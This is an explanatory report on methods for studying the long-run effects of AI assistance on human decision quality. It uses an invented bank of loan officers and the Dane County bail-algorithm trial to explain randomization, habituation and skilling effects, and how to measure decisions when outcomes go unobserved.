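# Designing credible studies of the long-run effects of AI assistance on human decision quality

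## What a claim about AI and judgment compares

AI assistance is advice or a draft from an AI system that a person may use while still making the final decision. Radiologists use it to read scans, some judges see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial, and researchers have tested general-purpose chatbots as a second opinion for physicians. Most experiments test whether people decide better with the AI than without it on the day of the experiment. It is harder to determine how months of this help affect the people who receive it, and views on this are opposed.

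In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measured worry, which may or may not be justified. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) compares two field studies. In one, school students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam without it. In the other, customer-support agents seem to have kept some of their gains when their AI system went down.

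Part of the disagreement is about what "AI makes people's judgment better" means. An invented bank can illustrate the different meanings. It has 60 loan officers in 12 branches, five to a branch. Each officer decides 20 applications a week, or about 1,000 a year, so the whole bank decides about 60,000 a year. Some of the officers have an AI that recommends approval or refusal. The officer sees the recommendation and then decides, so the officer is the decision-maker, and the applicant is the person the decision concerns. Decision quality is how good the decisions are by some stated standard, which for now is the share of applications an officer gets right. This standard assumes the bank can always find out which decisions were right. In practice it can't, because an applicant it refuses never gets the chance to repay.

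A manager who says that the AI improves judgment could mean one of three things. The first is that officers get more applications right while the recommendation is on the screen. This is a claim about assisted performance, and a test in the first week could support it. The second is that officers who have had the AI since January decide better with it in December than they would have if it had never arrived. By then they have had a year to learn the tool's weak spots, or to stop checking it. The third is about unassisted performance. If the AI were taken away in December, officers who had used it all year would decide better alone than they would have if they had never had it.

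These comparisons can give opposite results. The AI might add five percentage points in the first week and three in December, yet leave officers two points worse on a day when the system is down. That loss matters even if the AI is nearly always available, because officers also need their own judgment every day to notice bad recommendations.

A drop in accuracy when the AI is removed is also easy to misread. If an officer gets 79% of decisions right with the AI and 75% the day after it is removed, her own judgment may not have worsened, because she may have got 75% right even if she had never used it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) stresses this difference between a change in the person and the loss of the tool. To tell which has happened, the bank has to know how the officer would decide alone if she had spent the year working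 without the AI.

### The year that did not happen

One officer, Ana, got 70% of her applications right last December, before the AI came, and 82% this December, after a year with it. The AI may not account for the whole 12-point gain, because Ana also has another year of experience and this year's applicants may be easier to judge. If she would have reached 74% without the AI, its effect is 8 points.

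That 74% is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if things had gone differently. Statisticians call the 82% and the 74% Ana's two potential outcomes for this December, one for each history she might have had. The effect of the AI on Ana is the difference between them, but nobody ever observes both. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) illustrates this with a headache that goes away after an aspirin. The sufferer seems to have seen both outcomes, pain without the aspirin and relief with it, but they belong to different moments, and the headache might have passed by itself. Similarly, Ana's result last December doesn't show how she would have done this December without the AI.

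Suppose someone could see both histories for four officers. The invented figures give the percentage of December's applications that each officer gets right.

| Officer | AI since January | Never had the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 82 | 74 | +8 |
| Ben | 79 | 78 | +1 |
| Carla | 71 | 76 | −5 |
| Dev | 84 | 76 | +8 |
| Average | 79 | 76 | +3 |

The average effect is 3 points, but the effect on any one officer can differ a lot from that, and Carla is worse off with the AI. Studies still usually estimate the average, because they can do so without seeing both columns for the same person. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including who it compares with whom and when. Here it is the average difference, in December, between a year with the AI and a year without it.

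The result now depends heavily on how the bank assigns the AI. If officers choose for themselves and happen to choose well, Ana, Ben and Dev take the AI and Carla declines. Users then average 81.7 against Carla's 76, a gap of 5.7 points, when the true average effect is 3. Ding gives a more extreme example, in which a simulated "perfect doctor" gives a treatment only to the patients it will help. The treatment harms patients by about half a unit on average, yet the treated patients come out more than two units ahead of the rest, because the patients it helps would have done well without it. When a "clueless" doctor flips a coin for each patient instead, the comparison gives −0.55, very close to the true average effect.

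The coin works because how it lands doesn't depend on anything about the patients. With four officers, we can check this by hand. There are six ways to pick two of them for the AI. If chance picks Ana and Ben, the bank compares their average of 80.5 with 76 for Carla and Dev, and finds a gain of 4.5. The other five draws give −0.5, 6, 0, 6.5 and 1.5. The six results average exactly 3, the true average effect. So random assignment, in which chance alone decides who gets the AI, doesn't overstate or understate the effect on average, although any single draw can be far from it.

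### How far off one draw can be

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from draw to draw. For the six results above, it is about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the effect, as expected with only four people.

The real bank sees only one draw, so it has to estimate the standard error from how much officers differ within each group. Suppose it randomly gives the AI to 30 of its 60 officers, and the two groups average 79% and 76% in December. Officers within a group typically lie about 6 points from their group's average (a standard deviation of 6). The standard error of the 3-point difference is then √(6²/30 + 6²/30), or about 1.5 points. The formula uses the number of officers rather than decisions because the bank makes 60,000 decisions a year but randomly assigned only 60 officers, and the thousandth decision by the same officer adds much less information than a new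 officer would.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, as *On variation and uncertainty* explains, so here it runs from roughly 0 to 6 points. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) explains what the 95% means. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0 and 6. The bank's data are consistent with an AI that does almost nothing and also with one that prevents six wrong decisions in every hundred, so the fact that the interval reaches zero is only weak evidence that the AI has no effect.

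### Officers who never open the tool

Researchers can randomly assign officers access to the AI, but they can't make them use it. Suppose that 20 of the 30 officers with access use the recommendations and get 83.5% right, while the other 10 never open the tool and get 70%. All 30 officers with access then average 79%, compared with 76% for the officers without it.

Intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group they were randomly assigned to, which gives 79 minus 76, or 3 points. Dropping the ten non-users gives 83.5 minus 76, or 7.5 points. The second figure overstates the effect of using the AI, because the ten non-users were weak officers with or without it, and the group without access still includes officers like them. If that group also consists of 10 officers at 70% and 20 at 79%, the users gained 83.5 minus 79, or 4.5 points. The other 3 points come from comparing stronger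 officers with the whole group without access.

Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, describe the same problem in a trial of two kinds of breathing support, where 117 of 1,766 patients ended up on a treatment other than the one they were randomly assigned. Some switched because they were getting worse, so regrouping patients by the treatment they received would have moved sicker patients from one group to the other. Analysts can't simply correct for this afterwards because the traits that affect both compliance and outcome usually aren't measured, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*.

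Whether 3 or 4.5 is the more useful figure depends on the decision. A bank deciding whether to buy the AI for all its officers needs the 3, because some of them will always ignore it. An officer deciding whether to open it cares more about the 4.5, but estimating that figure requires further assumptions, including that the AI has no effect on officers who never open it. In a long study, the gap between access and use will probably widen, because people have a year to stop using the tool or, if they began without it, to find one of their own.

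### What one afternoon leaves open

The bank could run its experiment in an afternoon by giving each officer 20 old applications and tossing a coin to decide who sees the AI's recommendations. Random assignment works as well in an afternoon as over a year, so the answer would be credible for that afternoon. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions also use a single session, measure accuracy and trust right after it, and can't determine whether the effects persist.

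Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials in papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Of these, 206 took place in a laboratory or used made-up cases. All the trials had someone use the AI more than once, but only 51 examined whether its effect changes with repeated use or lingers after the AI is gone. The counts are approximate because this was a rapid review, in which an AI tool did the screening and one researcher checked and often corrected the data, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

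By December, the officers will have learned where the AI tends to go wrong, so an afternoon's test may underestimate how much it helps. Their trust in it can also rise or fall. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it too little, but they also consider people who gradually come to agree with whatever it recommends. Wang and Baiocchi define four separate effects to distinguish such changes from the AI's initial impact.

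Skills may fade as well. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that after 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading, people who lost the AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Their sessions were too short to show whether this effect grows over a year of use or passes by the next morning. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) proves that, in a mathematical model of skill and reliance, AI can raise performance at first and still leave it lower in the long run than no AI would. Only data from real offices can show how often this happens there.

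The AI may also change between January and December. A potential outcomes analysis assumes that "having the AI" means one definite thing. Wang and Baiocchi assume an algorithm that stays fixed throughout the trial, and they acknowledge that large language models break this assumption, since a model's output depends on what the user types and can shift as it accumulates context about that user. If the supplier also replaces the model in June, the December result reflects a mixture of two products. The bank could keep the old version for the year, but it would then be studying a tool it may no longer be able to buy.

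A longer study is the obvious remedy, but it can go wrong in more ways. If the bank never settles which histories it is comparing, it may combine effects that run in opposite directions. It may score decisions by a standard it can observe only for the loans it granted. When it switches the AI off to test officers' skill, it may instead measure their surprise at losing the tool. If the study stops in March, the bank may mistake a novelty effect for a lasting gain. Officers without the AI may pick up habits from colleagues in the same branch who have it. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that long controlled studies also lose participants, include only people willing to take part, and may change the behaviour of people who know it is being logged. Sixty officers may be too few, however many loans they decide. If the AI was not randomly assigned, officers'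 reasons for using it get mixed up with its effect, and even the results of a well-run randomized trial in a clinic or a school may not apply to a bank. With a year of data on many outcomes, the bank can almost always find one on which the AI looks beneficial, unless it publicly registered its hypotheses and analyses before seeing any results.

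## Four effects of repeated AI use

By December, an officer at the bank could have any of four histories with the AI: she has had it all year, she has never had it, she first saw its recommendations this month, or she has just lost them after eleven months of use. Wang and Baiocchi's framework compares decision quality under these four histories at the same date. Here is a new set of invented figures for month 12.

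| History | January to November | December | Correct in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | without | without | 70% |
| Constant user | with | with | 74% |
| First-time user | without | with | 78% |
| Just lost the AI | with | without | 66% |

Each percentage is what all 60 officers would average if every one of them had that history.

In Wang and Baiocchi's notation, i labels the decision-maker, t the time, and N the number of decision-makers. D is the decision and Y the outcome that follows from it. The brackets after D hold the history, written as ones (AI shown) and zeros (AI hidden). 1^≤t means the AI is shown at every point up to and including t, 0^≤t means it is hidden at all of those points, and (0^<t, 1) means it is hidden before t and shown at t. Wang and Baiocchi use t to count single decisions, but in the loan example t counts months, and Y is the share of the month's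 applications that an officer gets right.

```
Global       τₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(1^≤t))    − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0^≤t))    ]
Immediate    δₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0^<t, 1)) − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0^≤t))    ]
Habituation  Δₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(1^≤t))    − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0^<t, 1)) ]
Skilling     λₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(1^<t, 0)) − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0^≤t))    ]
```

The global effect compares a bank where every officer has always had the AI with one where no officer ever has. Here it is 74 − 70, or +4 points. The immediate effect is the difference the AI makes to officers who first get it in December, which is 78 − 70, or +8. The habituation effect compares two groups who both have the AI in December and differ only in whether they had it before, which gives 74 − 78, or −4. The skilling effect makes the same comparison between groups without the AI in December, which gives 66 − 70, or −4.

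The first-time users' 78% enters the immediate effect with a plus sign and the habituation effect with a minus sign, so it cancels when we add the two: (78 − 70) + (74 − 78) = 74 − 70. The global effect therefore always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, or τ = δ + Δ, whatever the figures are. This split comes from Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, who had in mind cases such as monthly energy reports mailed to American households. Households cut their consumption after the first report, but the effect shrank dramatically after a few more. (Readers who go back to that paper should know that its λ is the habituation effect.)

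The skilling effect belongs to a different sum, in which the global effect equals the skilling effect plus whatever the AI currently adds for people used to it: 4 = −4 + 8. The 8 is the gap between constant users at 74% and officers who have just lost the AI at 66%. Trattner (2026) calls this gap the tool-removal cost in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. In an outage in December, the bank's constant users would do 8 points worse than they do with the AI, but only 4 points worse than officers who never had it.

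### Two banks with the same result

The usual year-long trial, in which half the officers have the AI, would show a gain of 4 points. That figure is correct, and it means the bank is better off in December for having had the AI all year. But a second bank could get the same result for quite different reasons.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70% | 70% |
| Constant user | 74% | 74% |
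| First-time user | 78% | 72% |
| Just lost the AI | 66% | 72% |
| Global effect | +4 | +4 |
| Immediate effect | +8 | +2 |
| Habituation effect | −4 | +2 |
| Skilling effect | −4 | +2 |

At the second bank, officers benefit more from the AI with practice and also decide better without it, perhaps because they have learned from its recommendations. Their managers probably don't need to change anything. At the first bank, half of the AI's initial benefit has gone by December, and the officers make worse decisions than they used to when the system fails. A manager who sees only the +4 cannot tell which bank she runs. To find out, she needs to randomly assign some officers to start using the AI late and others to stop early. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial of this kind, the stepped double wedge design.

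At each bank, the habituation effect equals the skilling effect, but the formulas don't require this. Wang and Baiocchi simulate decision-makers whose response to the AI drifts with use while their unassisted performance stays the same. The two effects can also have opposite signs. If the first bank's constant users scored 80% instead of 74%, the habituation effect would be +2 and the skilling effect would still be −4, meaning that the officers had become better at working with the AI and worse at working alone.

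### Six patterns and their remedies

The immediate, habituation and global effects can each be positive or negative, which makes eight combinations. Two are impossible, since two gains can't add up to a loss, or two losses to a gain. Wang and Baiocchi interpret the other six, but they suggest remedies only where the immediate and habituation effects have opposite signs. In the other two rows, the last column is this report's inference from the signs.

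| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Helps at once, and more with use | Keep the AI, and check the skilling effect separately |
| + | − | + | Helps at once, less with use, but still helps | Regular extra training; show the AI only where it helps most |
| + | − | − | Helps at once but does harm by time t | The same, with a stronger case for suspending the AI meanwhile |
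| − | − | − | Harms at once, and more with use | Withdraw or rebuild the AI, since practice makes things worse |
| − | + | + | Harms at once but helps by time t | Practice on realistic cases before real ones; an interface that is easier to learn |
| − | + | − | Harms at once, less with use, but still harms | The same, and no wider use until the global effect turns positive |

The first bank is in the second row, but it would need good data to know this. If it split its 60 officers equally among the four histories, and officers again varied by 6 points within each group, every effect would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the habituation effect would then run from about −8.4 to +0.4, so the bank couldn't even be sure of its sign.

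The signs also don't identify the cause. A benefit that fades may mean that officers have started to follow the AI blindly or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which, but a formula in an appendix to their paper also helps. It uses "yielding" decisions, in which the officer follows the AI's recommendation when she sees it but would have gone against it had she never had the tool. A loan decision has two options, so either the officer's own choice or the AI's is right in each of these cases. Yielding therefore gains a correct decision when the AI is right and loses one when it is wrong.

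Suppose first-time users yield to the AI on 20% of applications, and the AI is right in 70% of those. Per hundred applications, they gain 14 correct decisions and lose 6, for an immediate effect of +8. After a year, the benefit could shrink to +4 because officers have stopped looking at the recommendations and yield on only 10% of applications, gaining 7 and losing 3. It could also shrink to +4 because they now yield on 40%, including many cases where they should have trusted themselves, gaining 22 and losing 18. The benefit falls by 4 either way, but officers need a reason to read the recommendations in the first case and a reason to doubt them in the second.

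The bank can tell these apart if it records the AI's recommendation for every application, even when the officer doesn't see it. It can then check how much more often users agree with the AI than officers who never had it do. This works only if officers never reject a choice because the AI recommends it, as a resentful officer might.

### When the effect changes during the year

Suppose that in January, officers without the AI got 66% of applications right and officers with it got 76%. The global effect that month was +10 points, and so was the immediate effect, because nobody had yet had time to adapt. By December the global effect is +4, a fall of 6 points. The officers' growing carelessness with the AI does not necessarily account for the whole fall.

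Wang and Baiocchi show how to divide the change. Since τ = δ + Δ at any time, and the habituation effect at time 1 is zero,

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ + Δₜ) − (δ₁ + 0) = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ.

For the bank, this is (8 − 10) + (−4) = −6 points. Repeated use of the AI accounts for 4 of the 6 points. The other 2 come from a smaller immediate effect, which is unrelated to earlier use of the AI. The immediate effect was smaller here because officers without the AI improved from 66% to 70% with a year's experience, so the AI had fewer mistakes to prevent. A different mix of applicants, or a policy that pushes officers to refuse more loans, could also change the immediate effect.

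Following the same users through the year would give a third answer, a drop of 2 points, from 76% in January to 74% in December. This understates the habituation effect by half, because general experience raised their scores over the same period. Only the officers who first get the AI in December, and reach 78%, show how well constant users might be doing by then without habituation.

### Skill lost and skill never acquired

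We also need the January figures to interpret the skilling effect, because it can be negative even when judgment hasn't declined. Officers who lose the AI in December get 66% right alone, the same as officers working alone in January, while their colleagues without the AI improved by 4 points over the year. The skilling effect is therefore −4 points. It would also be −4 at a bank where officers started at 70%, stayed at 70% without the AI and fell to 66% after a year with it.

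Medical writers distinguish deskilling from never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* defines deskilling as the erosion of a capability someone already has, and never-skilling as the failure to develop one because the AI does the work through which it would have formed. The paper credits this distinction to Berzin and Topol, along with a third risk, mis-skilling, in which people absorb the AI's errors. Wang and Baiocchi call any negative skilling effect deskilling and describe it as people becoming worse decision-makers. Their formula can't establish that, because it compares users at one date with people who never had the AI. It can show that users decide worse alone than they otherwise would have, but not whether they lost a skill or never acquired it.

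A January test as hard as the December one would show whether the AI users had got worse or the other officers had improved. With random assignment, the skilling effect equals, on average, the users' change in unassisted performance minus the change among officers who never had the AI. This is 0 − 4 at the first bank and −4 − 0 at the second, so the effect is −4 at both. Trattner likewise insists that doing worse than people who practised without AI is not necessarily deterioration, and that a study needs comparable tests over time to measure deterioration.

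An experiment with logic puzzles gives a small example of the first pattern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone in the first and last phases, and in the middle phase some of them could buy AI hints with points. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66, and those with cheap hints by 1.32. All three groups improved on average, but the people with cheap hints seem to have learned less. The evidence for that difference is weak, because it passes only a lenient one-sided test, and the whole session took about an hour.

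A study that follows only users has the opposite limitation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used an AI that spots polyps. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 31.9% before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. After adjustment for differences between patients, there was no clear change from before to after. This is some evidence against a large loss of skill, although the uncertainty is wide. But the before and after phases were roughly 17 months apart on average, and doctors early in their careers might well have improved over that time without any AI. Without a comparison group that never had the AI, the study can't estimate the skilling effect and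 wouldn't detect skills that doctors failed to develop because they used it.

Even a clear fall in such a study would be hard to interpret. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, cases or general trends, and proposes a randomized rollout in which researchers measure expertise beforehand. The problem is worse for newcomers, who have little skill to measure at the start. *AI as Teammate* (2026) finds no direct evidence yet of never-skilling (failing to develop a skill in the first place) in medical trainees, but suggests that this may be harder to detect than lost skill because assessments tend to assume the person was once competent. The difference between losing a skill and never learning it matters to the bank because experienced officers who are losing their skill may need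 refresher sessions, while new hires may need to spend some months without the AI first.

### What the definitions assume

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial, gives one definite recommendation per case and doesn't adapt to its user. The bank's approve-or-refuse tool meets these assumptions. They also assume that an officer's decisions depend only on her own history with the AI and not on her colleagues', which is doubtful when five officers share a branch. Finally, they assume that her decisions don't depend on what will happen later, but if she knows in October that she will lose the AI in December, she may start practising without it.

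Finally, the AI must affect the outcome only through the decision. If Ana would approve an applicant with or without the AI, the loan has to turn out the same either way. This condition fails if the recommendation also leads her to offer a smaller loan.

A chatbot violates all three assumptions about the tool, as Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge. This matters most for the habituation effect, which is supposed to compare people who have the same AI in December but different histories of using it. A constant user's chatbot may have a year of stored context about her, while a first-time user's has none, so the comparison mixes a change in the officer with a change in the tool. The bank could clear the stored context before the December test, but it would then be testing something its officers don't normally use. This is less of a problem for the skilling effect, because neither group has the chatbot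 when the bank measures it.

Chatbot users often choose what to ask as well, so the cases themselves can change. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two models that help people write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the better model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the other on only 30%. The better model's first replies are so good that most of its users move on to difficult requests, while most of the other model's users stay with routine ones. In the second round, the better model succeeds 72% of the time and the worse one 83%.

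Li compares two models rather than AI with no AI, but the same thing could happen between constant and first-time users. People who have learned what a chatbot can do may bring it harder problems and so appear to have got worse. Studies of loan officers partly avoid this problem because loan officers don't choose their applicants. A study of analysts or programmers would have to give everyone the same tasks, or its results would reflect both how well people work and which tasks they choose.

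When the AI system is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks itself, the assumption about the decision is the one most likely to fail. If the agent chases missing documents or reminds borrowers about payments, borrowers may repay more loans even though the officers approve the same people. The bank could still compare repayments under the four histories, but it could not attribute any difference to its officers' judgment.

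## Measuring the quality of decisions

Each of the four effects is a difference in decision quality, so the bank needs a way to tell good decisions from bad ones. The obvious way is to track whether the loans are repaid, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on the AI's assessment. But a loan can take years to go bad, so a one-year study has to rely partly on early signs such as missed payments. Luck also affects the results, since an officer can sensibly approve a borrower with a 3% chance of default who then loses her job and defaults. Such bad luck affects officers with and without the AI alike, so it makes the comparison noisier without biasing it. A more serious problem is that the bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

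### Loans the bank refused

The decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, a difficulty statisticians call the selective labels problem. A bank that looks only at the default rate among approved loans therefore rewards caution, as these invented figures per 1,000 applications show.

| | Without the AI | With the AI | Very cautious officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 660 | 475 |
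| Approved and defaulted | 70 | 60 | 25 |
| Refused | 300 | 280 | 500 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 10% | 8.3% | 5% |

If a study assigns applications to groups at random, each group receives about the same number, G, of applicants who would repay a loan. Officers without the AI approved 630 of these applicants and wrongly refused G − 630. Officers with the AI approved 660 and wrongly refused G − 660, which is 30 fewer whatever G is. They also made 10 fewer bad loans, so the AI prevents 40 errors per 1,000 applications, lowering the error rate by 4 percentage points.

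The bank still doesn't know how many errors either group made. G could be anything from 660 to 930, so the error rate without the AI could be anywhere from 10% to 37%. But the global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects are all differences between groups, so G cancels out. This works only if applicants are assigned to officers at random. If branch managers send harder files to the officers who have used the AI longest, G will differ between groups and the calculation will fail.

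The cautious officers have the lowest default rate, but they wrongly refuse 155 more good applicants than the officers without the AI while avoiding 45 bad loans, a net increase of 110 errors per 1,000. Their caution could still be the better policy if a default costs the bank more than about 3.4 times as much as a lost customer (155 divided by 45). The bank should decide the relative cost of the two errors before it sees any results, because that choice can determine which group is judged better.

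### The bail trial in Dane County

This argument comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) first reported the trial. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The assessment is much simpler than a chatbot, but the judge is in the same position as the loan officer.

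Between mid-2017 and 2019, a computer calculated a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half. Raji and Liu (2025) note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a single judge took part and saw the scores for even-numbered cases. Arrestees didn't know whether the judge had seen a score, so the score could affect their behaviour only through the bail decision.

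Cash bail takes the place of the refused loan here. When someone on a signature bond misses court, the court can record a wrong release. When the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe how the arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond, so unnecessary bail is invisible. But the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups of cases:

```
unnecessary bail + correct releases   (judge with the score)
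  = unnecessary bail + correct releases   (judge alone)

so: change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

change in total loss = change in wrong releases
                       + ℓ × change in unnecessary bail
```

ℓ is the weight given to one unnecessary bail order relative to one wrong release. When ℓ = 1, the last line is the change in the overall error rate.

Imai (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a set of slides for a talk on the same work, prints the counts needed to do this by hand. The judge decided 943 cases alone and 948 with the score, and happened to grant 705 signature bonds in each group. Of the people released by the judge alone, 218 missed a court date and 487 did not. With the score, the numbers were 221 and 484. Wrong releases therefore rose from 23.1% to 23.3% of all cases, and correct releases fell from 51.6% to 51.1%, so unnecessary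 bail must have risen by about 0.6 points. The same steps for all three outcomes give these changes, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Wrong releases | Unnecessary bail | All errors | 95% interval for all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent crime | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

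These are simple differences. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjust for each case's characteristics and again find no significant change in any of the error rates. For missed court dates and new crimes, the intervals around the simple differences include both five fewer and five more errors per hundred cases, though the paper calls its estimates relatively precise. A reduction of five errors per hundred is larger than most effects a bank could hope for, so the trial gives no sign that the scores helped but doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

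Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). This doesn't show that the judge's decisions improved, because the recommendations can be wrong. An officer who copies every recommendation from a tool that is right 75% of the time agrees with it every time but gets a quarter of her decisions wrong. Some studies nevertheless use agreement with the AI as their measure of success, and by that measure this trial would have found a clear improvement.

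### Comparing the judge with the score alone

The score never determined a decision by itself in Dane County, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate, within limits, how well it would have done alone. When the judge granted a signature bond, the arrestee's later behaviour shows whether the score's recommendation was right. When the judge imposed cash bail and the score recommended it, both were right or both were wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. The comparison is uncertain only for cases where the judge required bail and the score recommended release.

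In 89 of the 943 cases that the judge decided alone (9.4%), the score would have released someone whom the judge did not. If all 89 people would have behaved well, the score was right in each of these cases and the judge was wrong; if none would have, the reverse is true. If both kinds of error count equally, the difference in error rates between the score and the judge therefore lies within a range about 19 points wide. In the other half of the trial, the judge released more of the people whom the score would have released, so their behaviour is known. By the printed counts, this narrows the range to at most about 14 points.

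That range was narrow enough to support some conclusions. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. For new violent crime, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher. For missed court dates, the judge clearly does better only if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release, so the comparison is ambiguous if the two errors count equally. The same method works for any system that can process the old files, including one that didn't exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and found that its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. Newer models might do better, and researchers could test them on the same data.

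All these results come from interim data on around 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The definition of a correct decision is also debatable, because it depends only on what an arrestee would do on a signature bond. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would miss court on a signature bond, even if he would also miss court after posting bail. Of the 238 people on whom the judge alone imposed cash bail, 58 still missed a court date. This matters less for loans, because an applicant who is refused a loan can't default on it.

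For a study of long-run effects, the bigger limitation is that one judge decided both groups of cases. By 2019, the judge deciding cases without the score had been seeing it in other cases for up to two years. The trial can't estimate the global or skilling effect, because no judge went without the score throughout. The bank can use the method for handling missing outcomes, but it also has to randomly assign officers to the four histories.

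### Reference answers that contain the AI's opinion

The bank could ask a panel of senior officers to judge a sample of files instead of waiting for outcomes. A panel can assess refused applications as well as approved ones, and can finish within weeks. But its members will disagree on hard cases, and they may share the officers' biases. If everyone at the bank underrates self-employed applicants, a panel of its own staff will mark that mistake as correct.

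The panel also has to work without the AI. Otherwise the reference answers lean towards the AI's recommendations, and officers who follow it score well for that reason alone. Suppose officers working alone would go against the AI on 100 applications, and the AI is right on 50 of them. Officers with the AI follow it on 60 of the 100 but can't tell when it is right, so they get 30 right by following it and 20 by resisting it. Officers without the AI also get 50 right, so the true effect is zero.

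Now suppose the panel sees the AI's recommendation on each file and accepts it on 20 of the 50 files where it is wrong. The panel's answers then match the AI's on 70 files instead of 50. Officers without the AI now score only 30. Officers with the AI score 42 on the files where they follow it and 12 on the others, or 54 in all. An AI that does not improve accuracy therefore appears to add 24 points on these files. If these files make up a fifth of all applications, the AI appears to add almost 5 points overall, which is more than the global effect at either of the two banks in the previous section.

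The bias can also grow during the study. If the panel's members start using AI in their own work in the spring, their answers in December will be closer to the AI's than their answers in January were, and the AI will seem to help more over time. The bank can avoid this by having the panel judge a set of old files before the AI is introduced and using those answers for the whole year. It should also hide the officers' decisions from the panel. For old loans that the bank approved, it can compare the panel's answers with how the loans turned out.

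### Confidence and the choice not to decide

Good judgment includes knowing when one might be wrong. An officer is well calibrated if she is right on about 80% of the applications where she is 80% confident. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports poor calibration in a preliminary test of its questions, where people picked the right one of two answers 47% of the time but were 64.3% confident on average. The questions were deliberately hard, and hard questions tend to produce overconfidence. A bank that finds its AI users overconfident would therefore need to know whether officers without AI are too.

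Calibration can't replace accuracy as a measure of decision quality. An officer who gets 70% of applications right and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't show which decisions to check. Calibration is useful as a second measure because an AI can change how sure people are without making them right more often.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong, so following its advice would rarely help. In the first four experiments, participants could ask for the AI's answer, and in the last it appeared automatically.

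When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without the AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while those with it declined between 1% and 6%. In the three experiments that scored correctness, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without the AI, their average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With the AI, average confidence was 75.9, but people got 10% right.

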